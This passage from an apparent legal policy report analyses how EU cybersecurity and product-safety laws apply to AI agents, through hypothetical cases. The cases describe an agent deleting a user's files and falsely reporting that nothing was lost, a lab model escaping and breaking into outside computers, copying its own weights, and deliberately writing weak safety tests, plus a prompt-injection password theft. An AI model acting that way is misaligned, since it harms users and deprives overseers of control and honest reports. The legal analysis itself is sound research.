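The Act also requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible, so that nobody has to accept new functions to stay safe. This may not be feasible with a retrained model, because the same training run can make the model more resistant to planted instructions and also change how it writes code. A customer who wants only the first change may have to accept both.

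If the narrow reading is correct, the tendency in case B is not a vulnerability and these handling duties do not apply to it. But a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product does not meet Annex I must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and an agent that changes data without the user's authority arguably does not meet Annex I. This duty is less detailed than vulnerability handling, but it applies even when there is no attacker.

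### High-risk AI and the missing standards

AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, must also meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of that Act. Lawmakers wanted to avoid checking the same thing twice, so under Article 12 of the CRA, such a system counts as meeting this requirement if it satisfies Annex I of the CRA and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands.

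The conformity assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure. The exception concerns products that the CRA lists as important or critical, such as password managers and operating systems. If the AI Act would let the provider of such a product do its own assessment, the cybersecurity part follows the CRA's procedures instead, which can be stricter.

Article 12 of the CRA covers only cybersecurity. Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and the CRA does not change those requirements. A recruitment agent could meet the cybersecurity requirements and still break the AI Act because it behaves unpredictably. This fits the narrow reading, since lawmakers evidently saw security as one part of making an AI system dependable and dealt with the rest elsewhere. Few coding agents will be high-risk, so Article 12 would seldom affect cases A and B.

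Article 15's list of AI-specific weaknesses includes poisoned training data, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the list poorly suited to agents because it concentrates on tampering at particular points. The list does not mention an agent that someone uses to carry out a harmful plan over time, or one that combines harmless steps into a harmful result. Only "model flaws" could describe misalignment without an attack, and the term is too vague for a developer to know what to test.

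Standards would normally supply that detail, but so far they don't cover AI agents. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues counted 41 planned standards for the CRA. Of these, 26 deal with particular types of product, such as browsers, firewalls and smart meters, but none with AI agents. The general standards cover familiar matters such as access control and encryption, but not planted instructions or unexpected behaviour by a model. Thirteen of them are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the requirements they explain take effect.

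A working group at ETSI, a European standards body, agreed to exclude browsers with AI agent functions from its standard for browsers. According to Nannini and colleagues, the technology was changing too quickly, and industry and researchers had too little experience of it to agree on good practice. That is a reasonable concern, because a manufacturer that followed a premature standard would be legally presumed to conform even if the standard did not work. But the exclusion means that the maker of such a browser has to show compliance directly with the general requirements of Annex I.

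A separate committee is writing a standard on AI-specific threats for the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues found no formal coordination between this standard and the CRA standards, and no published guide to how the two sets of requirements fit together.

### Security that expires after the sale

Most of these duties are based on the assumption that a manufacturer can roughly assess its product's security before sale, and that the assessment will stay accurate for a while. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that AI has made this assumption false for every connected product, including those without AI.

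The argument is that the CRA requires a process for keeping products secure more than it requires secure products, and that this process works only under certain conditions. Finding flaws must be slow and expensive, and manufacturers must be able to know at the time of sale which flaws an attacker could use. Exploitation must be rare enough to notice, and repairs must arrive before most attacks do. AI agents that search for flaws weaken all four conditions.

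Mayoral-Vilches thinks the CRA can handle a larger number of flaws, because manufacturers may deal with the most dangerous ones first. It works badly when flaws are found quickly. If an agent finds a flaw the week after a camera passes its assessment, the camera becomes easy to attack even though nobody has changed it. The camera isn't reassessed, because only a substantial modification of the product triggers a new assessment.

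The main evidence is a public dataset of 3,549 flaws with known exploits. The median time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021, about five in 2023 and zero by 2025. Over the same period, the share of these flaws that attackers could exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges several limits to these figures. They cover only flaws that somebody exploited, which are around 1% of all published flaws, and that proportion is falling. The zero is partly a result of counting in whole days. Most of the decline came before AI agents could do this work, so AI did not cause it, but AI may remove the little time that is left. The EU's own vulnerability database shows the same trend, but 1,628 of its 1,632 usable entries also appear in the American catalogue, so it offers little independent confirmation.

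The proposed remedy is continuous assessment, in which a defensive AI agent keeps testing the product against current attack methods. In trials, such an agent reduced the share of objectives that an attacking agent achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which sells the defence system used in these trials and would gain from a law requiring continuous AI defence, so someone else needs to repeat the trials. The dataset on exploits does not depend on the company.

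The paper also makes the CRA look more static than it is. Manufacturers must update the risk assessment during the support period, test regularly and correct a product that no longer conforms. The Act lacks an outside check after the sale that responds to new methods of attack, but this is a smaller gap than having no review at all after certification.

Mayoral-Vilches sets aside AI systems as regulated products, but the point about knowledge applies to them at least as strongly. A developer may test a model before release and find no tendency to destroy files, and a researcher with a better test may find one six months later in the unaltered model. A company that has not looked very hard can also more easily comply with the ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The duty to test discourages this, but nobody has yet settled what an adequate test for misalignment would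 be.

### Reporting and the test cases

The reporting duties in the EU's CRA have applied since September 2026. Article 14 requires a report of any actively exploited vulnerability in the product and any severe incident that affects the product's security. Reports go to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team through a shared online platform.

In both situations, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also tell the affected users. The response team passes on the information that market surveillance authorities need.

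Case A fits the vulnerability trigger because a malicious actor used a weakness in the agent, without the customer's permission, to obtain passwords. The manufacturer must report this once it has reliable evidence, which may take some time if the customer has not noticed the theft. The Act does not settle whether the vulnerability is the particular trick or the agent's general tendency to obey planted text. On the first reading, every new wording that works could require a new report. On the second, one report might cover years of attacks and would give the authorities very little information. A security researcher who demonstrates the same trick in good faith triggers no duty to report.

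In case B there is no malicious actor, so only the severe-incident trigger could apply. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. An agent that deletes the customer's files has arguably shown that it cannot protect them. But in recital 68, lawmakers described severe incidents as ones that affect the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, such as when an attacker inserts malicious code into the update channel. A deletion on a customer's computer is very different, so most manufacturers would conclude that they need not report it, and an authority would have difficulty proving them wrong.

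The manufacturer might not hear of the loss anyway. The agent reported success, so the customer complained only a week later, and the 24-hour reporting period starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware. Anyone may report an incident or a near miss voluntarily, but the response teams may deal with compulsory reports first. Preparation seems to put compulsory reports first too. Koutidis and colleagues rehearsed the reporting procedure with an invented case of an exploited flaw in a software component, but did not rehearse a report that their own model had misbehaved. They found that only one person had access to the reporting account and that nobody had written down who should give legal approval.

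So the CRA helps most in case B through its pre-sale duties to assess risk and protect data, which do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the Act requires a report of the theft in case A and probably requires nothing about the deletion in case B.

In case C, the Act places no duty on the laboratory as the model's developer, because it has not supplied the model. The exception is if the model also interferes with the systems the laboratory uses to build a product it sells. Customers might then receive altered code, and the laboratory would probably have to report a severe incident even though nobody acted maliciously.

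If the model entered the other organisations' computers through a flaw in commercial software, the software's maker may also have to report. It must report the flaw if a "malicious actor" exploited it, but lawmakers surely had people in mind when they used that term, and nobody at the laboratory wanted the break-in. A maker that finds unauthorised access in its customers' logs will probably report it before anyone knows that the intruder was a model. If the laboratory admits the escape first, the maker could argue that there was no malicious actor and nothing to report, although the flaw is just as dangerous to its other customers.

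## Does cybersecurity law for organisations reach models used inside a lab?

The CRA does not apply to a model until its developer supplies it to somebody. The NIS2 Directive instead regulates organisations and the networks they run, so a developer that falls under it must secure its internal systems whether or not it sells what it builds there. NIS2 is therefore the general law most likely to govern internal deployment, although its drafters wanted to protect networks and data, not to control how a model behaves.

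### Which organisations NIS2 covers

NIS2 (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022) covers organisations of the types listed in its two annexes if they are at least medium-sized and operate in the EU. A company is at least medium-sized if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Annex I includes energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure. Annex II adds sectors such as food, manufacturing, digital providers and research. Large organisations from Annex I are "essential entities", and most others are "important entities", which get lighter supervision.

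Neither annex mentions AI developers, so a frontier lab has to fit a category meant for some other business.

| NIS2 category | Which AI developer might fit | Usual status if large | Covers firms with no EU establishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing provider | One that sells access to a hosted model | Essential | Yes, if they offer services in the EU |
| Data centre provider | One that runs a data centre for others | Essential | Yes, on the same condition |
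| Managed service provider | Perhaps one whose agent runs customers' IT systems | Essential | Yes, on the same condition |
| Online search engine | Perhaps one whose chatbot searches the web | Important | Yes, on the same condition |
| Research organisation | One that mainly does research it hopes to commercialise | Important | No |

The cloud category fits best. It covers digital services that give customers on-demand, remote access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources. The European Parliament and Council's recitals include software as a service and list applications among these resources, and the National Cyber Security Centre Finland's *Digital infrastructure, digital services and ICT services* repeats this description. A business that buys access to a model through a programming interface comes close to the definition, because it can take as much capacity as it needs without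 talking to the developer's staff. A consumer chatbot fits less well because its users don't administer anything. But many frontier developers sell both, and one qualifying service is enough to put a developer in the category.

The directive excludes in-house data centres that a company runs for its own purposes, so owning a large training cluster does not by itself make a developer a data centre provider. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads this exclusion as limited to a single legal entity. It thinks many companies that provide IT services to others in their corporate group are probably covered, so the directive might apply to a sister company that runs a lab's cluster.

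A research organisation is one whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. The definition fits a start-up that trains models but has nothing to sell yet. It excludes universities, and a company with millions of paying customers would say its primary goal is serving them, not research.

Whether NIS2 applies also depends on where an organisation is based and where it offers services. A cloud provider from outside the EU that offers services in the EU must appoint a representative in a member state, and that state's authorities then supervise the provider. If it appoints nobody, any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it. Listing prices in euros or mentioning European customers might count as offering services in the EU, but having a website that Europeans can open does not. The representative rule does not cover research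 organisations, which fall under the member state where they are established. A Californian lab that sells nothing in Europe and has no office there is therefore outside NIS2.

### From the cloud service to the research cluster

If a lab qualifies as a cloud provider, NIS2 should cover the clusters where its staff use unreleased models, as well as the servers its customers use. Article 21 covers the systems an organisation uses "for their operations or for the provision of their services", and a cluster that staff use in this way is part of the lab's operations. According to the recitals, the systems covered are primarily private networks that the organisation's own IT staff manage or that it has outsourced.

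This conclusion is weaker when one company does the research and another sells the service, because NIS2 binds legal entities. Suppose an American developer sells in Europe through an Irish subsidiary, while the parent company trains and tests its models in California. The subsidiary must secure the systems behind the service it sells, which may include the parent's servers for the released model. But it doesn't use the parent's research cluster, so its duty may not extend that far. An authority could argue that the parent itself offers the service, but the directive does not clearly settle the point.

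### The model as an insider

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the organisation's systems. These measures must cover at least ten areas, including incident handling, backups, suppliers and access control. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) adds detailed requirements for cloud providers and similar businesses, but not for research organisations.

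Several of these requirements suit AI agents well. The company must block network communication that its operations do not need, separate development and testing systems from production, and grant access on the principle of least privilege. Its access policy must cover access by people and by other systems, "such as applications". An internal agent with its own credentials is an application in this sense, so the company must authorise and record its access and review it at planned intervals.

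A misaligned model that abuses this access looks a lot like a disloyal employee. The European Commission considered employees who misuse their access rights, but its remedies are background checks, awareness training and a disciplinary process. None of these makes sense for a model, and the regulation defines a "user" as a natural or legal person.

System failure is a better legal fit. NIS2 takes an "all-hazards approach", under which organisations must protect their systems from system failures and human error as well as malicious acts. If a model deletes its developer's training data, part of the system has failed, and nobody needs to prove what the model intended. But a security team that treats the model as a possible system failure may prepare as it would for a disk failure, by keeping backups, and overlook the possibility that the model will try to get around the controls.

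Neither label fits when the model compromises nothing. Under NIS2, as under the CRA, an incident requires harm to data or services. A model that reads only the files it is allowed to read, and then deliberately writes weak safety tests for its successor, may not cause an incident. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a similar weakness in the rules meant to keep financial services running, mainly in Britain. A credit-scoring model can answer every application on time while its scores get steadily worse, and monitoring built to detect outages will miss the decline. NIS2 is somewhat broader because it also protects the integrity of data, but calling a model's bad answer corrupted data is a stretch.

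### Guarding the weights and containing the model

Protecting a model's weights from theft is a familiar security problem, and NIS2 handles it well. Its recitals mention industrial espionage and trade secrets, and a closed model's weights are normally a trade secret because they are valuable, secret and guarded. Its requirements on encryption, restricted access and staff vetting help protect the weights.

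NIS2's reporting rules also help. A cloud provider must report any incident that has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of its trade secrets, however few customers are affected. This applies even if no person stole the secrets, so the developer would have to report a model that copied its own weights to an outside server. NIS2 therefore covers this form of loss of control almost exactly.

A model can cause harm by sending commands from the developer's servers while its weights stay where they are, so containing its actions is a separate problem from protecting its weights. The developer in case C could have guarded its weights perfectly without preventing the break-ins. The network rules are more useful here, since an agent with no route to the internet cannot enter a stranger's computer. But many research tasks need some connection, and the company decides how strict to be mainly by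 looking at risks to its own systems, which an escaped model might not damage.

Two phrases in Article 21 give outsiders some protection. Organisations must limit the impact of incidents on their customers "and on other services", and the severity of possible incidents includes their "societal and economic impact". An authority could use these phrases to demand stricter isolation for a model with strong hacking skills. It would find it harder to make the developer test whether the model tends to escape, because the duty to test covers the security measures, not the behaviour of the software they contain.

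### When harm to outsiders counts

NIS2 has the same basic reporting timetable as the CRA's rules on severe incidents, and the deadlines run from when the organisation is reasonably certain that a significant incident has happened. For cloud providers, the Commission has drawn up a list of what counts as significant, and the recitals call it exhaustive, though member states may be stricter. The main criteria are:

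- a direct financial loss to the provider of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower;
- exfiltration of the provider's trade secrets;
- a death or considerable damage to someone's health;
- unauthorised and "suspectedly malicious" access that could cause severe operational disruption;
- a complete outage of more than 30 minutes;
- compromised service data, if the cause seems malicious or the impact reaches 5% of EU users or one million, whichever is smaller (strictly, it must exceed that number).

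Only the criterion on death and health clearly protects people with no connection to the provider. If a model damages such a person's computers, the damage counts only to the extent that it costs the provider money. The European Commission includes legal advice, forensic work and other incident expenses in the provider's costs, but not administrative fines. Whether a developer must report a break-in could therefore depend on how much the incident costs the developer itself.

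Research organisations fall under the directive's more general test, which includes considerable damage to "other natural or legal persons". A small lab could therefore have a wider duty than a large cloud provider to report harm suffered by outsiders. However, Article 23 also refers to incidents with a significant impact on the organisation's services, and a lab without customers could argue that it provides no services.

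Under NIS2, if a model tries to escape and the controls hold, that is a "near miss", which the developer may report but doesn't have to. Such reports would be among the best early evidence of loss of control.

### Supervision, managers and fines

Article 20, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, requires the management body to approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold members of that body liable for infringements.

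Authorities can inspect an essential entity at random, order audits and demand documents without waiting for a problem. They may also issue binding instructions on measures "necessary to prevent or remedy an incident", which could include cutting an internal agent off from the internet. If the entity ignores their orders, they can ask a court to temporarily bar its chief executive from managing it. They begin supervising an important entity, such as a research organisation, only when evidence suggests an infringement.

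Each member state must set the maximum fine for essential entities to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the maximum must be at least €7 million or 1.4%, again whichever is higher.

These powers are strong enough to stop a dangerous internal use, but the authority has to know about it. NIS2 does not require a developer to announce that it has started using a new model. The AI Act has separate rules that are relevant to internal use.

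### Changes under way

Some countries have not yet passed the national laws that NIS2 depends on. France, where the AI developer Mistral is based, was due to pass its law by October 2024. Boero (2026), in *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France*, reports that the National Assembly postponed its examination of the bill again in October 2026 because of a disagreement over encryption.

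The Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports in its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, a package of amendments to digital laws. A company could use the portal for an incident that it must now report separately under several laws. This would make reporting easier but would not make more events reportable. The law firm Osborne Clarke has marked the proposed changes in the text of NIS2. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to agree a final text with the European Parliament. The portal would be separate from the CRA's reporting platform, which began operating in September, as Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026) describes.

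The planned replacement for the Cybersecurity Act is also still a proposal. The Commission published it in January 2026 with amendments to NIS2 meant mainly to simplify compliance. CircleID's *CENTR Warns Against Excessive Burdens in EU Cybersecurity Overhaul* reports that Europe's national domain registries support the new act but object to its supplier restrictions and to overlapping compliance rules.

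### The test cases

In case A, a seller that hosts the agent's model is probably a cloud provider, and it would probably have to report the stolen passwords because a malicious action compromised data that its service was processing. Case B involves no malicious action and only one customer, so the seller probably does not have to report it. NIS2 may help more through the duties it places on the customer. A hospital, for example, must manage its own backups, and a sound backup system would have kept a copy of the deleted files for longer than a week.

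In Case C, NIS2 covers the systems from which the model escaped if the company that runs the laboratory also sells access to its models in the EU. An authority could find an infringement if the laboratory had left open a connection that the task did not need, even if the laboratory lost nothing. The authority could then order stricter isolation and impose a fine.

The laboratory might still have no duty to report the escape. The list of significant incidents includes unauthorised access to "network and information systems" without specifying whose, but the recital refers to the provider's own systems. Unless the weights also left the laboratory or someone's health was at risk, the laboratory would have to report mainly if the escape could cost it more than €500,000.

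The organisations that the model entered may have to report the intrusion if NIS2 covers them and the harm is serious enough. Cloud providers need only suspect that the intrusion was malicious, so they avoid the CRA's difficulty over whether a model can be a "malicious actor". NIS2 does not entitle the organisations to compensation from the laboratory. The laboratory does not have to warn them either, because it has to inform only its own customers, although an authority can require it to make a significant incident public.

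## Can consumer product-safety law cover harms that are not about security?

The CRA and NIS2 do not cover a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. The GPSR may, because it protects consumers' health and safety whatever the cause of the danger. The European Commission thinks the GPSR covers such advice, but Nannini and colleagues see a gap in the law here.

### What makes a product safe

The central rule of the European Union's GPSR (*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) is that companies may supply only safe products. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". Those risks must be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety. Risk means the probability that a hazard causes harm, combined with the severity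 of that harm.

None of these definitions requires an attacker, or even a fault. A kettle that scalds people because of its shape is dangerous even if it is made exactly as designed. An AI system that injures its user by doing something nobody intended also fits these definitions, so the CRA's difficulty with the word "exploit" does not arise here.

Article 6 lists what to consider when assessing safety. Much of the list, such as packaging and whether a product looks like food, suits physical objects, but several entries suit AI, including the product's effect on other products, the risk to vulnerable users such as children, and "the evolving, learning and predictive functionalities of the product". The last entry responds to the problem of products that become riskier after they are sold. *General product safety regulation* (Evroux, 2023), a briefing for members of the European Parliament,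 reports that a study of the old rules found that products using machine learning can change over time in this way. The entry does not specify how much change is acceptable or how to test for it.

The recitals of the EU's General Product Safety Regulation treat mental health as part of health. They cite the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and tell manufacturers to consider the mental-health risks of connected products, especially for children. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) add that a product's design should not put consumers' cognitive abilities at risk or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep.

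The GPSR could cover one mild but plausible form of misalignment. Suppose a developer trains a companion chatbot to keep conversations going, and the chatbot learns to discourage lonely users from seeing their friends. Neither the developer nor the users wanted this, no attacker is involved, and the data is intact. If the users' growing isolation could harm their mental health, the GPSR would require the developer to treat it as a safety risk.

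Before sale, the manufacturer must analyse the product's risks internally and write technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years. No outside body checks the analysis. A product that meets European standards is presumed safe, as elsewhere in product law. Without such standards or national safety rules, the assessment draws on less precise criteria, such as codes of good practice, the state of the art and what consumers can reasonably expect. For a chatbot, the state of the art could include the safety tests that leading developers publish, and a company that skipped a test all its competitors run would have to justify the omission. But a product is not considered dangerous merely because a safer competitor exists.

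After sale, the manufacturer must give consumers a way to complain, and must investigate their safety complaints and keep a register of them. If the manufacturer has reason to believe the product is dangerous, it must immediately correct the problem, withdrawing or recalling the product if necessary, and warn consumers and the authorities. It must also report any accident in which its product kills someone or seriously harms their health.

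### The dispute over software

All of this applies to AI software only if software is a "product". The GPSR defines a product as "any item" that a company supplies, free or for money, and that consumers are meant or likely to use. The definition does not mention software.

Lawmakers had several chances to mention standalone software (software sold separately from any device). According to Evroux, the European Parliament called in 2020 for product-safety rules that would clearly cover it. In its impact assessment, the Commission compared a reform that excluded software with one that included it, and preferred the second. The lawyer Gasser writes in *General Product Safety Regulation* that the French government, which then chaired the Council of the EU, proposed the words "any tangible or non-tangible item" in January 2022.

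The Parliament's lead negotiator, Dita Charanzová, opposed the idea a month later. According to Niang's *MEPs' compromise effort on proposed EU General Product Safety Regulation*, she argued that including software would be disproportionate and would leave basic questions open, such as which standards would apply and which authority would supervise. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation on General Product Safety* (October 2022) set out the negotiating texts side by side. The Commission, Parliament and Council versions all used the words "any item", and none included "non-tangible".

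The drafting history weakens the Commission's reading but does not settle whether the law covers pure software. Opponents can infer that lawmakers considered covering software and decided against it, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls the inclusion of pure software "questionable in view of the legislative process". But lawmakers may have thought that "any item" already covered software, or may have left a disagreement for the courts.

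The final wording also supports both sides. Article 15 requires companies to be able to name whoever supplied them with "any software embedded into the product", which treats software as part of another product. But Article 13 covers modifications "by physical or digital means", and the manufacturer may identify a product by any suitable element if a serial number makes no sense.

That flexibility answers part of an objection that the technology industry raised during the negotiations. The Disruptive Competition Project's *No, standalone software isn't a "product"* asked whether developers would have to give their software a batch number, and argued that an app was very unlikely to injure anyone. A version number would probably serve as the batch number. The claim about injury is hard to maintain for chatbots that people consult about medicines or suicidal thoughts.

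Most lawyers at first assumed that the GPSR covered software only as a component of a physical product, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software*. In November 2024, two weeks before the GPSR began to apply, the Commission published answers to common questions that treated software itself as a product. Cooley's alert *European Commission* (2024) called this position controversial. The current version of those answers, the European Commission's *EU General Product Safety Regulation*, states that standalone software is a product. It adds that the GPSR is "not to be seen as a software regulation as such", because it governs only the safety aspects of software.

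The Commission went further in its 2025 guidelines, which list "apps and software products, including for example chatbots" among the products that the GPSR covers. The guidelines are not binding, and Bertuzzi (2024) wrote in *AI sector has another EU law to think about* that settling the question might take years of litigation.

The Commission's reading seems the better one. The GPSR is meant to cover products that no other law makes safe, and its definition of a product as "any item" is very broad. But a company ordered to withdraw a profitable chatbot would have a strong incentive to challenge that reading in court, and could make a respectable argument.

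It is also unclear whether the GPSR covers chatbots used in a browser. The GPSR excludes services unless the company supplies a product in the course of the service. The Commission's examples of such products include gym machines that customers operate themselves. A browser chatbot could qualify too, since the user operates it directly and the Commission mentions chatbots without specifying where the software runs. The developer would argue that it supplies only replies, as a telephone helpline does. If browser chatbots do qualify, the GPSR covers them even though the CRA normally excludes them as remote services.

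### How the GPSR and the Cyber Resilience Act fit together

Suppose a company sells a health app with a built-in chatbot. The app is a product with digital elements under the CRA, and its users are consumers, so both the CRA and the GPSR could apply. Under Article 2 of the GPSR, if another EU law sets specific safety requirements for a product, the GPSR applies only to the risks that those requirements do not cover.

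Article 2 also contains a more drastic rule for products under "Union harmonisation legislation", the family of EU product laws that includes the CRA. It exempts these products from whole chapters of the GPSR, including most of the manufacturer's duties and the provisions on market surveillance. Oddly, under this rule the health app's company would still have had to supply an app that was safe from non-security risks, but the GPSR would not have required it to analyse those risks, document them or correct the app.

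Article 11 of the CRA prevents this. As reproduced in Prighter's *General product safety*, it makes the missing chapters apply again to products with digital elements for risks that the CRA does not cover, provided that no other harmonisation law sets specific safety requirements for the product. Prighter's *Recital 50* states the same condition.

For the health app, the theft of a user's records therefore falls under the CRA, and advice to take a dangerous dose falls under the GPSR with all its duties. If a toy maker puts the same chatbot in a doll, EU toy law sets specific safety requirements, so Article 11 does not restore the excluded GPSR chapters. The GPSR's basic safety requirement still covers any risk that toy law leaves out.

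Article 11 starts to apply with most of the CRA, on 11 December 2027. Until then, consumers still have the GPSR, whose list of things to assess includes protection against malicious third parties where an attack could affect safety. But a manufacturer could argue that the CRA's reporting duties, in force since September 2026, already make its app subject to harmonisation legislation, so that most GPSR duties have lapsed until Article 11 restores them. An authority could answer that a duty to report flaws is not a requirement for the product itself. Lawmakers are also unlikely to have intended a 15-month gap in product-safety protection.

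The AI Act has a similar relationship with the GPSR. Recital 166 of the Act describes the GPSR as a safety net for product-related AI systems that are not high-risk, and the Commission's guidelines likewise state that the GPSR covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products. "Low-risk" refers here to the Act's legal categories, so a general chatbot can fall outside the high-risk category and still give a harmful answer to a user in distress. The recital does not resolve the dispute over software, because a developer could argue that it assumes there is already a product to which the AI system relates.

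### Harms that fall outside

The GPSR protects consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession. It does not cover an agent that only companies can buy and that consumers are unlikely to use. But a product that began as a professional tool comes under the GPSR once consumers can foreseeably use it. A coding agent that anyone can subscribe to with a credit card is probably a consumer product, even if most subscribers are programmers.

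The harm must also affect health or safety. This excludes most of the harm a misbehaving agent can do on a computer, such as losing files or spending its user's money. The entries below assume that software is a product and that the CRA's design requirements already apply.

| What a consumer's AI agent does | Covered by the CRA? | Covered by the GPSR? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends stored passwords to an attacker | Yes | Only for health or safety risks that the CRA leaves out |
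| Deletes family photographs on its own initiative | Probably, as a risk to data | No |
| Recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine | No | Yes |
| Encourages a user's emotional dependence on it | No | Yes, if it threatens mental health |
| Nudges millions of users towards one political party | No | No |

The last entry shows how closely the law is tied to the individual consumer. A safety assessment covers what could happen to the people who use a product. A model that slightly changed each user's beliefs could have a large effect on an election without harming anyone's health. Loss of control is difficult to cover for the same reason. An agent that secretly copied itself to other computers would pose little immediate danger to the person who bought it, and the GPSR's duties concern that person far more clearly than they concern the public.

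Another difficulty is evidence. A manufacturer must act when it has reason to believe that its product is dangerous "on the basis of the information in that manufacturer's possession". A developer that has not seen a harmful tendency in its tests may honestly have no such information. The complaints register is supposed to reveal what tests miss, but it works badly for a product that can mislead its users. If a chatbot persuades someone to give up treatment, they will not complain about the advice while they still believe it.

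The precautionary principle helps a little. The GPSR requires both companies and authorities to take it into account. The Commission explains that the principle allows protective measures when the science is uncertain but a preliminary objective evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern. If outside researchers showed that a chatbot repeatedly encouraged self-harm in realistic conversations, an authority would not have to wait for an injury before acting. A theoretical argument that advanced systems tend to seek power would probably not be enough, because it does not identify a danger in a particular product.

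As under the CRA, a start-up that sells a companion app under its own name is responsible for the app's safety, even if it rents the model from a laboratory. Article 6 at least makes clear that the start-up must assess the model, since it covers "non-embedded items" that determine how a product works. The start-up can test how the model replies to distressed users and block some of those replies. The laboratory can avoid the manufacturer's duties by arguing that it supplied a service to a business.

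Authorities do not seem to have used the GPSR against AI so far. There appear to be no press reports of a GPSR measure against a chatbot or other AI product, although a national authority may have acted without publicity. In 2026, authorities ran a coordinated check of online shops that covered nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). They checked, for example, whether a listing named a responsible person in the EU. Checking whether a companion chatbot harms its users' mental health would need quite different skills.

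### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation shows that product law can address autonomy directly. It sets requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", such as a robot whose control system learns from experience. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* notes that the EU's recent changes to its AI rules have not moved that date.

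The control system of such a machine must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. These rules come closer to addressing misalignment than anything in the GPSR or the CRA, because they limit what the machine may do and require that people can intervene, without requiring anyone to find out why it went wrong.

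Some machine-learning systems also need a stricter check before sale, which the manufacturer must involve an outside body in. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes the categories, which cover safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. An example would be a learned vision system that stops a saw when it detects a hand.

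IBF Solutions reports that four manufacturers' associations asked the Commission to delay these rules, partly because the categories still had no settled meaning. For example, it is unclear whether a model "evolves" if its parameters stay fixed after sale and only its behaviour varies with the situation. Europe's trade union confederation opposed any delay, arguing that a machine whose safety depends on AI needs an independent assessment. In 2026, the associations revised their request, dropping the point about AI and asking only for more time on cybersecurity.

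The EU has since given the Machinery Regulation a larger role. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will apply through the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. The Commission has to add them by further legislation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because workers' lives already depend on functions that AI performs.

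The same package narrows what the AI Act treats as a safety component. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance do not count. This test can miss dangerous failures in systems that are not meant to keep people safe. For example, a planning model that directs a warehouse robot can injure someone, but its provider will describe its purpose as moving boxes. The Machinery Regulation's limits on self-evolving control systems are more useful here because they apply whether or not a system is classed as a safety component.

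These rules work partly because a machine has a physical place and a fairly narrow job. An engineer can fence off a robot arm and fit a stop button. But a general-purpose agent's "defined task" is whatever its user asks it to do, and its movement space is every system it can reach. Lawmakers could still borrow the idea by requiring consumer agents to have limited permissions and a reliable way to interrupt them.

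### The test cases

In a consumer version of case B, a retired teacher asks an agent to repair a diary program on a home computer. The agent deletes the files that were stopping the program from starting, including a record of heart medicine taken that week, and reports that nothing was lost. The teacher trusts the diary, sees no entry for the morning's dose, takes a second dose and ends up in hospital.

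If software is a product, the GPSR covers this harm. People foreseeably keep health notes on their computers, so the manufacturer should have considered what happens when the agent deletes files without asking and then misreports what it did. The manufacturer should have addressed this danger mainly through design, for instance by keeping copies of deleted files, since the recitals reserve warnings for the risks that remain. Once the manufacturer learns of the accident, it must notify the authorities, whether or not anyone attacked the agent.

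From December 2027, the result also depends on what counts as a cybersecurity risk under the CRA. If the CRA covers unprompted deletion, it requires the manufacturer to consider the effect on the teacher's health, and the GPSR may no longer apply to the same risk. If the CRA covers only attacks, the GPSR covers the overdose. But in that case, if the agent had deleted only holiday photographs, neither law would apply unless a court accepted that the teacher's distress was an injury to mental health.

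In case A, the GPSR matters only if the stolen passwords put a consumer in danger, for example by unlocking the front door. It does not apply to case C, because the laboratory has supplied no product and the harm falls on organisations that never used one.

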